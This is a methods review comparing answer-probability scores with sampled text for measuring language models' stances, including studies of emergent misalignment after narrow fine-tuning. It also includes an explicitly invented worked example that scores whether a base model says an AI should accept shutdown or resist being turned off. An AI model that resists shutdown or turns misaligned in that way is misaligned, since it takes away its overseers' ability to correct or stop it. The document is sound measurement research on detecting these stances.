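Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared option-letter probabilities with written replies on 414 opinion questions about public issues from OpinionQA. They tested six instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They asked each question ten times with the options shuffled. Each time, they recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token of the reply, then let the model write the whole reply by always taking the most probable next token.

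The models answered in many styles, and simple string matching identified the chosen option only 55% of the time. The team therefore labelled 2,070 replies by hand and fine-tuned a Mistral model to classify the rest. The classifier was right on 99% of the labelled replies kept out of its training. A version trained on only 80 replies reached 96%.

The mismatch rate is the share of cases where the most probable option letter differs from the option given in the written answer. It fell from 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 to 13.3% for the largest, and was generally lower for the Mistral family. A chat model often begins with "Sure!" or an apology, so the option letters share only the remaining probability at that position. The most probable letter may not be the one the model names a sentence later.

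The mismatch rate also depended on the instructions. Telling a model to start its answer with a single letter gave a lower rate than just telling it to select an option, for every model except one of the Mistrals. Showing an example of the format, which ended in "Answer: C", gave a higher rate than the single-letter instruction in five of the six models. With that example, C was the top first token for the largest Llama 2 about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction. Its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

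Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The smallest Llama 2 refused up to 51.4% of the time, either by choosing the survey's "Refused" option or by declining in its own words, while the largest refused less than 10%. A study that renormalizes over the substantive options would report opinions for the smallest model on questions it declines to answer. But a considerable share of the mismatches came from replies that did choose an option.

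In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether written answers also depend on option order. They reordered the options of MMLU questions several times and measured the entropy of each model's choices. The entropy is 0 if a model makes the same choice every time and 1 if it splits evenly between two choices.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
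| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were less sensitive to option order than first-token choices in models where the two often disagreed, and equally sensitive in models where they mostly agreed. In the two models where they disagreed more than half the time, the written answers had less letter bias than even the first-token choices corrected with PriDe. Gemma's accuracy was 30.2% when scored by first token and 50.8% when scored by its written answers.

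Part of the problem was reading the scores at the wrong position. Llama 2 started its replies with a space, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before giving a letter. When Wang and colleagues read the scores at the second or third token instead, the choices became slightly more robust, but still less robust than the answers in the text.

A model's text answers can stay the same across option orders simply because it refuses each time, even if it has no steady opinion. On the opinion questions in *My Answer is C*, the smallest Llama 2 had an entropy across option orders of 0.41 for its text answers and 1.19 for its first tokens under the loosest instruction. A model that refuses in every order has an entropy of zero, so this model's many refusals probably account for some of the difference.

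Both studies tested only instruction-tuned models and first-token scores, so they don't show whether base models' scores or full-answer scores match the text a model writes. Wang and colleagues call for tests of full-answer scores against text. Their models also date from 2023 and early 2024, and mismatch fell sharply with size within the Llama 2 family, so it is risky to apply the rates to larger models.

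*Look at the Text* defends using option probabilities for base models such as GPT-3 and OPT, arguing that these models follow instructions too poorly for their completions to be interpretable. This is a good practical reason to use the probabilities, but it doesn't show that they predict what the model writes.

### What a base model would say

An instruction-tuned model is ordinarily used to reply to users. A base model continues documents, and the question about closing city centres to cars could appear in a questionnaire, a forum thread or a party leaflet. "What the model would say" therefore needs a stated context, and it means the distribution of continuations sampled from the model in that context.

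If c is the context and S is the set of all continuations that express a certain stance, the chance of that stance is:

P(S | c) = sum of P(y | c) over every continuation y in S

Sampling estimates the sum, as it did in MoralChoice. The researcher generates many texts, drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, and calculates the share that take the stance. Common settings such as a low temperature favour the most probable tokens and so change the share. A study has to report its sampling settings along with the prompt.

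Changing the prompt can reverse a model's measured political leaning. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected written responses to 89 political statements from 11 models, including base versions of Llama, Mistral and Falcon. Averaged over all prompts, the base models were close to the political centre. But the base Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right after "Please respond to the provided statement". Its answers were also of poorer quality than the tuned models' answers, which made the estimates less certain. Still, a single score for this model's politics would depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

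A raw log-likelihood gives the probability of one exact string, which is only a small part of S. PMI and length-normalized scores don't give the probability of any event, and the exponential of a PMI score can exceed 1. Either score might still predict the share of texts that take a stance, but only comparing it with text sampled from the model can show that.

### Tests that include base models

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) makes the best-known argument for reading probabilities directly. One way to test whether a model has learned English verb agreement is to compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Another is to quote the same fragment, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the same two words after that question. If the model's answers to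 such questions matched its predictions perfectly, both methods would give identical numbers.

Across four tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, direct probabilities nearly always did as well as prompting or better. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy connect this with the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. On their account, a model's string probabilities would reflect its competence, while its responses to prompts would reflect its performance.

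This is weaker support for stance scores than the title suggests. Only one of the six models, text-curie-001, was a plain language model without further training, and both methods used the models' probabilities, so no model wrote any text. The argument also applies better to grammar than to stance. A model that gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" has learned something about grammar, whether or not it can answer questions about it. But a model that gives "Cities should ban cars" a higher probability than "Cities should welcome cars" may only have learned which sentence people write more often. How the model will answer a question is a matter of performance.

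Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They gave 88,910 multiple-choice questions to 95 base and instruction-tuned models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. Another model turned every answer option into a statement, such as a sentence naming a country's capital. They scored each statement on its own by its average log probability per token, and separately had each tested model write an answer to the question with its options listed.

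As model size increased, the accuracy of the written answers rose steeply, while the accuracy of the statement scores rose slowly and hardly changed with instruction tuning. Small models often did better by statement scores, and large ones did far better in writing. Instruction-tuned models made this switch at a smaller size. In a control with 51 models, the researchers scored the options in the original prompt, after the question and the list of options. The accuracy of these scores rose with model size much as the accuracy of the written answers did.

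So the larger difference was between scoring an answer with its question and scoring a statement alone. For stances, this suggests scoring answers in the prompt that the model will answer. The result doesn't show that the two methods agree question by question, because they can be right equally often on different questions. Bondielli and colleagues leave studying those mismatches systematically to later work. Their questions also had right answers, which larger models are more likely to know.

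In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) sampled agree-or-disagree answers and did not compare them with log-probabilities. The full title mentions "unaligned" models, which here means models that nobody has trained towards a political side. All 15 are instruction-tuned rather than base models.

It does include a useful comparison of short answers with longer text. The team trained two of the models towards the left or the right, then asked for opinionated summaries on four policy issues. The left-trained versions wrote the most left-leaning summaries and the right-trained versions the least, so the direction of the change carried over to longer text. Yet almost all the models still leaned left in the summaries, including those with right-wing training. A short-answer test can therefore detect a change in a model's stance but may not predict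 which side its longer writing will take.

### Two studies of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice. Two 2026 studies measured it using both answer probabilities and another model's judgments of sampled text, but they relied on the two methods differently.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. The medical model wrote one aligned and one misaligned answer to each test prompt. Their preference score, like Brazilek and Dunn's, compares the answers' mean log probabilities per token, but here a positive value means the misaligned answer has the higher mean. They warn that the score "does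 not directly estimate generated misalignment", so they also sampled 16 replies to each of nine prompts and had a judge rate them.

They then restored some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, to how they worked before fine-tuning. The table gives both measures on the same nine prompts. After restoration, the preference scores were measured with three heads restored and the text rates with five.

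| Fine-tuned on | Preference | Misaligned text | Preference, restored | Misaligned text, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | −0.009 | 38.9% | −0.066 | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 0.013 | 50.7% | −0.107 | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | −0.022 | 41.7% | −0.122 | 11.1% |

The preference scores were a poor guide to the amount of misaligned text. Before restoration, they were all close to zero, which would normally mean no preference, but 39% to 51% of the replies were misaligned. The scores convert to shares of about 50% for each model, which resemble the measured rates only by coincidence. The restored sports model's score of −0.122 converts to 47%, but only 11.1% of its replies were misaligned. Restoring a different number of heads for the text than for the scores could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

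The two measures matched more closely in how they changed. Both fell in every model, least in the medical one and most in the financial one. Fine-tuning had also raised the preference for misaligned answers on nine of ten other prompts in each model. With only three models, this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a score that can detect a shift without predicting how much misaligned text a model will write.

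One reason for the difference is that the score covers only two answers per prompt, while a model can give a bad answer in many other wordings. Another is that averaging over tokens shrinks the score gap between two long answers.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) uses answer probabilities as the main measure. The score, a log-probability margin, is the log-likelihood of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of matching length, averaged over prompts.

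Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on code with security holes, and other copies on the same code presented as teaching material for a security course. In the original discovery of emergent misalignment in 2025, the teaching version had largely prevented the broad misbehaviour. These are the results at the end of training, with three runs for each dataset:

| Fine-tuned on | Average rise in margin | Misaligned text |
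|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 39.5 | 2.25% to 5.25% |
| Educational code | 35.0 | 6.0% to 8.0% |

Nadaf prefers the margin for three reasons. The judge used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly counted how often it gave one particular score. The judged rates did not separate the two kinds of training. And researchers can trace the margin back through the model to see which way a training example pushes the margin, which they can't do with a count of judged replies.

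The second reason needs care because the judged rates gave the opposite order, with the educational models writing more misaligned text than the insecure ones in every run. Preferring the margin because it gives the expected order would be circular. However, the sampled rates are imprecise. They come from 400 replies to only eight questions, and the interval for the 5.25% rate runs from 0% to 15.25%. The margin hardly separated the datasets either, since it rose almost as much with the educational code. The clearest difference was in the first training step, which raised the margin more for insecure code than for educational code on 69% of the prompts. Nadaf does not present this measurement as a forecast of judged behaviour.

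A rise of 39.5 in log-odds makes the misaligned answer about 10¹⁷ times as probable relative to the aligned one. The text changed far less because the margin started at about −79 on average, so the aligned answers were still more probable after the rise. A margin can also rise because the aligned answer became less probable, perhaps through a change in style. Nadaf therefore reports the misaligned answer's log-likelihood separately where the data allow it.

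### What each measure does best

Probabilities are best for finding small changes. Telling a misalignment rate of 3% from one of 6% takes about 750 independent replies per model, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. A log-likelihood has no sampling noise, so it can reveal a change long before a few hundred samples would. It also needs no judge, and researchers can score exactly the same answers with every model.

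Generated text shows how the model behaves, including refusals, qualifications and answers that aren't among the listed options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that generated responses are what matters because users interact with them. It used language models to compare free-form answers with a reference answer, which measured the ability to produce correct answers much more accurately than multiple choice did. Opinion questions have no reference answer, so a judge has to identify the stance in the text.

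In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the cutoffs. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment measured a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and two judges from different model families. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, which a score from one pair of answers would also miss.

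### Testing a score against samples

Researchers can combine the two by sampling text for some items and testing which cheap score predicts it. For a base model, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Fix the contexts in which the stance matters, such as a survey form and a forum thread. Divide the questions by topic into a fitting set, a selection set and a test set, so that rewordings of one question don't end up in different sets.
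2. Sample perhaps 200 continuations per question in each context, drawing tokens with the model's own probabilities.
3. Classify each continuation as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral, refusing or off the subject. Have at least two people label a random portion to check the classifier.
4. Calculate every candidate score for the same questions in the same contexts: raw, length-normalized, PMI, calibrated and order-averaged.
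5. On the fitting set, estimate how each score relates to the sampled share.
6. Choose the score with the smallest error on the selection set, then measure its error once on the test set.

The classification step can distort the result even with a good classifier. Faulborn and colleagues trained theirs on 1,320 hand-labelled answers and tested it on 264 others. They kept only classifications with at least 90% confidence, which raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, to 0.93 but discarded about a third of the answers. If a classifier is most confident about emphatic answers, discarding the rest will make a model look more opinionated than it is. Having people label the low-confidence answers avoids this.

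The fitting step is necessary because the scores are on different scales. With two stances, a simple choice is:

log(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × score

Here s is the share of continuations that agree, among those that take either side. If the score is the raw log-odds between two answers and the fit gives a = 0 and b = 1, the score predicts the share without adjustment. A per-token score will usually need a b above 1, because dividing by length shrinks the log-odds. Using logistic regression to fit the curve to the counts of agreeing and disagreeing texts avoids infinite log-odds when every sample takes the same side. The shares of neutral answers and refusals need separate predictions.

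A useful score must have a lower error than a guess that gives every question the average share, but its error can't be expected to fall below the sampling noise. With 200 samples and a true share of 50%, that noise has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the raw score does as well as the corrected ones, the corrections don't help predict text in that context.

A successful test supports the score only for similar questions, models and contexts. Bhatt and Ivanova's bias corrections rarely kept their benefit when the model or prompt changed, so a fitted curve may not transfer well either. Rare positions are even harder to test. If a model takes a position once in 1,000 continuations, a researcher needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A prompt that makes the position more common would provide enough examples to fit the curve, but the curve might not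 hold in the original context.

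## One question scored by every method

The choice of score can reverse the reported stance when a researcher has no sampled text to check the scores against. Suppose the researcher asks a base model "Should an AI system accept being shut down?" and scores two answers in cloze form. The null input keeps the topic but drops the question, as in "Topic: shutting down AI systems. Answer:". All the numbers are invented, and the last two columns are log-likelihoods.

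| Answer | Tokens | Characters | After the question | After the null input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 3 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| No, it should resist being turned off | 8 | 37 | −9.6 | −9.0 |

The margin is the score for "Yes" minus the score for the long answer, so a positive margin means a lean towards accepting shutdown:

- raw: −1.6 − (−9.6) = +8.0
- per token: −1.6/1 − (−9.6/8) = −0.4
- per character: −1.6/3 − (−9.6/37) = −0.27
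- PMI: [−1.6 − (−1.2)] − [−9.6 − (−9.0)] = +0.2

The researcher also tries the lettered form, with "accept" and "resist" as the options. Accepting gets a probability of 0.90 as option A and 0.30 as option B, for a mean of 0.60. The corresponding log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, and their mean of 0.67 converts to a probability of 0.66. The 0.60 is lower because averaging probabilities shrinks a preference when the letter bias is strong.

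| Score | Result for accepting | What the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | +8.0 | How much likelier is a reply that starts with "Yes" than one that starts with the long answer's exact words? |
| Per token | −0.4 | Which answer has the more predictable tokens, on average? |
| Per character | −0.27 | Which answer loses less log-probability per character? |
| PMI | +0.2 | Which answer does the question favour, compared with the null input? |
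| Contextual calibration, same null input | +0.2 | The same as PMI |
| Letters, mean probability | 0.60 | What share does accepting get if the order is random? |
| Letters, mean log-odds | 0.66 | How far does the model lean towards accepting, once a constant letter preference cancels? |

The same model's answer accepts shutdown under five of these scores and resists it under two. The four margins are also in different units, so their sizes can't be compared. The raw margin means "Yes" is about 3,000 times as probable as the long answer. The per-token margin means a typical token of the long answer is 1.5 times as probable as "Yes". The PMI margin compares how much each answer's probability changes when the question replaces the null input. Here both probabilities fell, but the probability of "Yes" fell by less.

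Exponentiating and renormalizing the summed log-likelihoods gives "Yes" a probability of 99.97%, while doing the same with the per-token averages gives it 40%. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) points out that only the first figure comes from the model's own distribution over the listed strings.

The 99.97% is still a poor estimate of how often the model would accept shutdown. It comes from comparing the probability of all replies that begin with "Yes" with the probability of a single wording of resistance, and the model might begin with a plain "No" far more often than it writes that whole sentence. Replacing "Yes" with "Yes, it should accept being turned off" would make the comparison fairer. If both answers had eight tokens, the raw margin would be eight times the per-token margin, so the two would always have the same sign.

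The PMI result is fragile too, because a null input that made the long answer 20% less probable would turn the margin negative. A bare "Answer:", which doesn't mention the topic, would probably lower the long answer's probability by much more than 20%.

### Contextual calibration and PMI as one formula

Contextual calibration and PMI give the same margin in the table because they make the same division. Let x be the question and n the null input. Let Z(x) be the summed probability of the listed options after the question, and Z(n) their summed probability after the null input. Contextual calibration renormalizes the options' probabilities in both prompts and then divides:

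[P(y | x) / Z(x)] ÷ [P(y | n) / Z(n)] = [P(y | x) / P(y | n)] × [Z(n) / Z(x)]

The first factor on the right is the ratio whose logarithm is PMI. The second factor is the same for every option, so it can't change the ranking or the log-odds between two options. Applying a softmax afterwards, as in the original formula, changes the reported strength but not the ranking.

*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) writes contextual calibration as this kind of ratio. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) uses log-odds instead. Each calibration method picks the positive label if its log-odds exceed a reference point c, and the methods differ only in how they set c. In the shutdown example, the log-odds of "Yes" are 8.0 after the question and 7.8 after the null input. Taking 7.8 as c, "Yes" wins by 0.2. Domain-context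 calibration would take c from random words, and Batch Calibration from the average over a batch of questions.

The two methods therefore always agree when they use the same null input, but in practice their null inputs usually differ. Zhao and colleagues keep the whole template, including any solved examples, and replace only the new case. Holtzman and colleagues use a short domain string. In their tests with four solved examples, the accuracy of the prior alone was identical for all five sets of examples, which suggests that the domain string appeared without the solved examples.

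This matters if the examples make one answer more likely. Suppose the shutdown prompt includes a solved example that ends in "Yes", which adds 0.5 to the log-likelihood of "Yes" after any question. A null prompt with the same example raises "Yes" by the same amount, so the subtraction removes the boost and the margin stays at +0.2. A domain string without the example leaves the boost in, and the margin rises to +0.7.

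A study must print its null prompt in full, because the name of the method doesn't identify which one it used. *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential* (2023) calls its method domain-conditional PMI but measures the prior with an empty input in the full template, much as contextual calibration does. The PMI variant in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* uses the same question without the solved examples as its reference. Applied to the shutdown question, that variant would subtract the model's existing preference among the answers and leave only what the examples added to it.

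If the prompt lists the options, the null prompt should arguably list them too. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) first measured the prior without the list, but rejected that version because a model's preferences among the option texts depend on the list's contents and length. The final version kept the list and removed everything else about the item.

Contextual calibration and PMI also both rely on a null input that may not be neutral. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) raises this objection to "N/A", and *Task Calibration* (2024) raises it to PMI's domain string.

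### The same item after further training

Suppose further training raises the long answer's log-probability to −8.6 after the question and −8.0 after the null input, but doesn't change the log-probabilities for "Yes".

| Margin for "Yes" | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | +8.0 | +7.0 | −1.0 |
| Per token | −0.400 | −0.525 | −0.125 |
| Per character | −0.274 | −0.301 | −0.027 |
| PMI | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

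The model is now 2.7 times as likely to give the long answer as it was before. The raw margin reflects the full increase in the answer's log probability, but the per-token margin reflects only an eighth of it because the answer has eight tokens. For a 16-token answer, the same increase would change the per-token margin by half as much, so a study that uses per-token margins to compare changes across items of different lengths will understate the changes in long answers.

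PMI shows no change at all, because the answer rose by the same amount in both prompts. In general:

change in raw margin = change in PMI margin + change in prior margin

The prior margin is the gap between the two answers after the null input. It fell from 7.8 to 6.8, so the equation here is −1.0 = 0 − 1.0.

The PMI margin fails to show the change only if the researcher remeasures the null scores after training. With the old null scores, the long answer's PMI would rise from −0.6 to +0.4 and the margin would fall from +0.2 to −0.8, the same −1.0 change as in the raw margin. A correction measured only once is a constant, so it cancels when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from another's. Two studies of the same training run could therefore disagree about whether the PMI margin changed if only one of them remeasured the null scores.

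This may also partly explain why Qian and colleagues found that PMI scores rose least steadily during pretraining. If training makes a right answer more likely in every context, PMI removes that part of the gain. PMI also subtracts a second log-likelihood, whose own fluctuations could have contributed.

Whether the missing change matters depends on what caused it. Suppose the new training text was full of stories in which AI systems resist being shut down. The model might predict resistance whenever a text concerns AI and shutdown, with or without a question. Users would encounter this tendency more often than one tied to a particular question. Yet PMI would remove its effect from the score, for the same reason that it penalizes an answer that fits many questions.

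The same numbers could also have a harmless cause. Perhaps the new text says "being turned off" where older text said "being shut down". The model would then write this sentence more often and its paraphrases less often, without taking the position more often than before. In that case the raw margin reflects a change in vocabulary, which PMI correctly removes.

A few more measurements would help to distinguish a change of vocabulary from a stronger disposition to resist. The researcher could score several wordings of resistance, such as "No, it should fight shutdown", and add up their probabilities. A stronger disposition raises the total, while a change of vocabulary moves probability from one wording to another. The researcher could also score the opposite answer in the same words, "Yes, it should accept being turned off". If that sentence also gained 1.0 after the question, the shared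 wording has probably just become more common. In lettered form the researcher scores only the letters, so a fall in the probability of accepting, averaged over both option orders, would point to a change in stance.

Research on document ranking has measured a case where a null input removes the signal of interest. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that rank documents by attention, the weights with which a model draws on one part of a text while processing another. These systems measure the attention from the user's query to each document, then subtract the attention measured with "N/A" in place of the query. The subtraction is meant to remove the advantage some documents get from their position in the prompt.

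The subtraction causes problems when the prompt also contains instructions. In one test, InstructIR, each query comes with a long description of the user and what they need. That description stays in the null prompt, where it already directs attention to the relevant documents, so the subtraction removes the effect of relevance along with the effect of position. In the second test, ExcluIR, the queries rule out certain content and all share one short instruction. The table shows ranking quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

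| Subtraction | InstructIR, Gemma-3-4B | ExcluIR, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.578 | 0.717 |
| Null prompt with the instruction | 0.275 | 0.809 |
| Null prompt without the instruction | 0.825 | 0.293 |

So neither null prompt is reliable in every case. Karypis and colleagues mix the two and choose the proportions using a small set of queries with known answers, which a study of opinions doesn't have. They work with attention scores rather than log-probabilities, and they call the likeness to PMI loose. But their condition for a useful subtraction, that the baseline be independent of the quantity being measured, applies to both. The shutdown example doesn't meet this condition, because the training under study changed the baseline.

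### How often real results change

The shutdown item is built to make the scores disagree. For real items, the best-known comparison is by Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*. They used a test of how people interpret language, with seven parts on subjects such as irony, metaphor and deceit. Each item describes a situation and offers two, four or five answers, one of which is the intended interpretation. The team obtained each model's choice in five ways:

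- let the model write a reply, and classify it by hand
- score the text of each option, raw or corrected for length or for its prior
- list the options and score their labels
- have the model rate each option on a five-point scale
- compare the model's numerical representations of the prompt and of each option.

No method was the most accurate for all four models. Scoring labels was best overall for text-davinci-002, Llama 2 7B and FLAN-T5-XL. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, written replies were the most accurate, followed by scoring option text and then scoring labels. Even for text-davinci-002, each of these three methods was the most accurate on some parts of the test. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models.

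Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that this freedom can lead even honest researchers to report the method that gives the most striking result, and they suggest registering the analysis in advance. Their models are old, their test is small, and they compared accuracies rather than individual answers.

Huynh measured how often three of the scores from the shutdown example led to the same answer, using newer models. The task comes from a board game. The model is given a hidden pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and has to choose a phrase, such as "about the size of a football", from a fixed list as a hint. Summed, per-token and PMI scores often ranked different phrases first. Huynh reports two rates of agreement between scores, 58.0% and 63.4%, but doesn't specify which scores each rate compares.

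The ranking of the seven models changed as well. The scores below measure how well the chosen phrase singles out the hidden pair, from 0 for the worst phrase on the list to 1 for the best. Picking a phrase at random gives 0.459.

| Model | PMI | Summed | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.670 (1st) | 0.654 (1st) | 0.655 (1st) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.472 (6th) | 0.598 (joint 2nd) | 0.601 (3rd) |
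| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.503 (4th) | 0.481 (7th) | 0.493 (7th) |

The best model kept its rank, but OLMo-2-7B was indistinguishable from random choice by PMI and clearly better than random by the other two scores. The base model's drop is small enough to be chance, since each figure is uncertain by about 0.06. Huynh chose PMI as the main score before running any model and reports every finding under all three scores.

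Consistency couldn't have shown which score to trust. For all 21 combinations of model and score, the choices depended reliably on which objects the model saw, but eight combinations were indistinguishable from random at picking out the pair.

Average accuracy can hide changes of this kind. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. On one set of bird photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 26.6% of the time when the correct option was the shorter one and 93.4% when it was the longer one. PMI changed these figures to 46.5% and 74.5%. The correction changed at least about a fifth of the answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled, so the average rose by only half a point. In a survey where the longer options tend to express one side of an issue, the same correction would move the result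 towards the other side.

Some findings hold under more than one scoring method. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that popular wrong answers draw models away from the right one, whether the researchers scored the letters or full sequences. They changed only the content of the options and kept the prompt format the same, so a constant preference for a letter could not have produced the effect.
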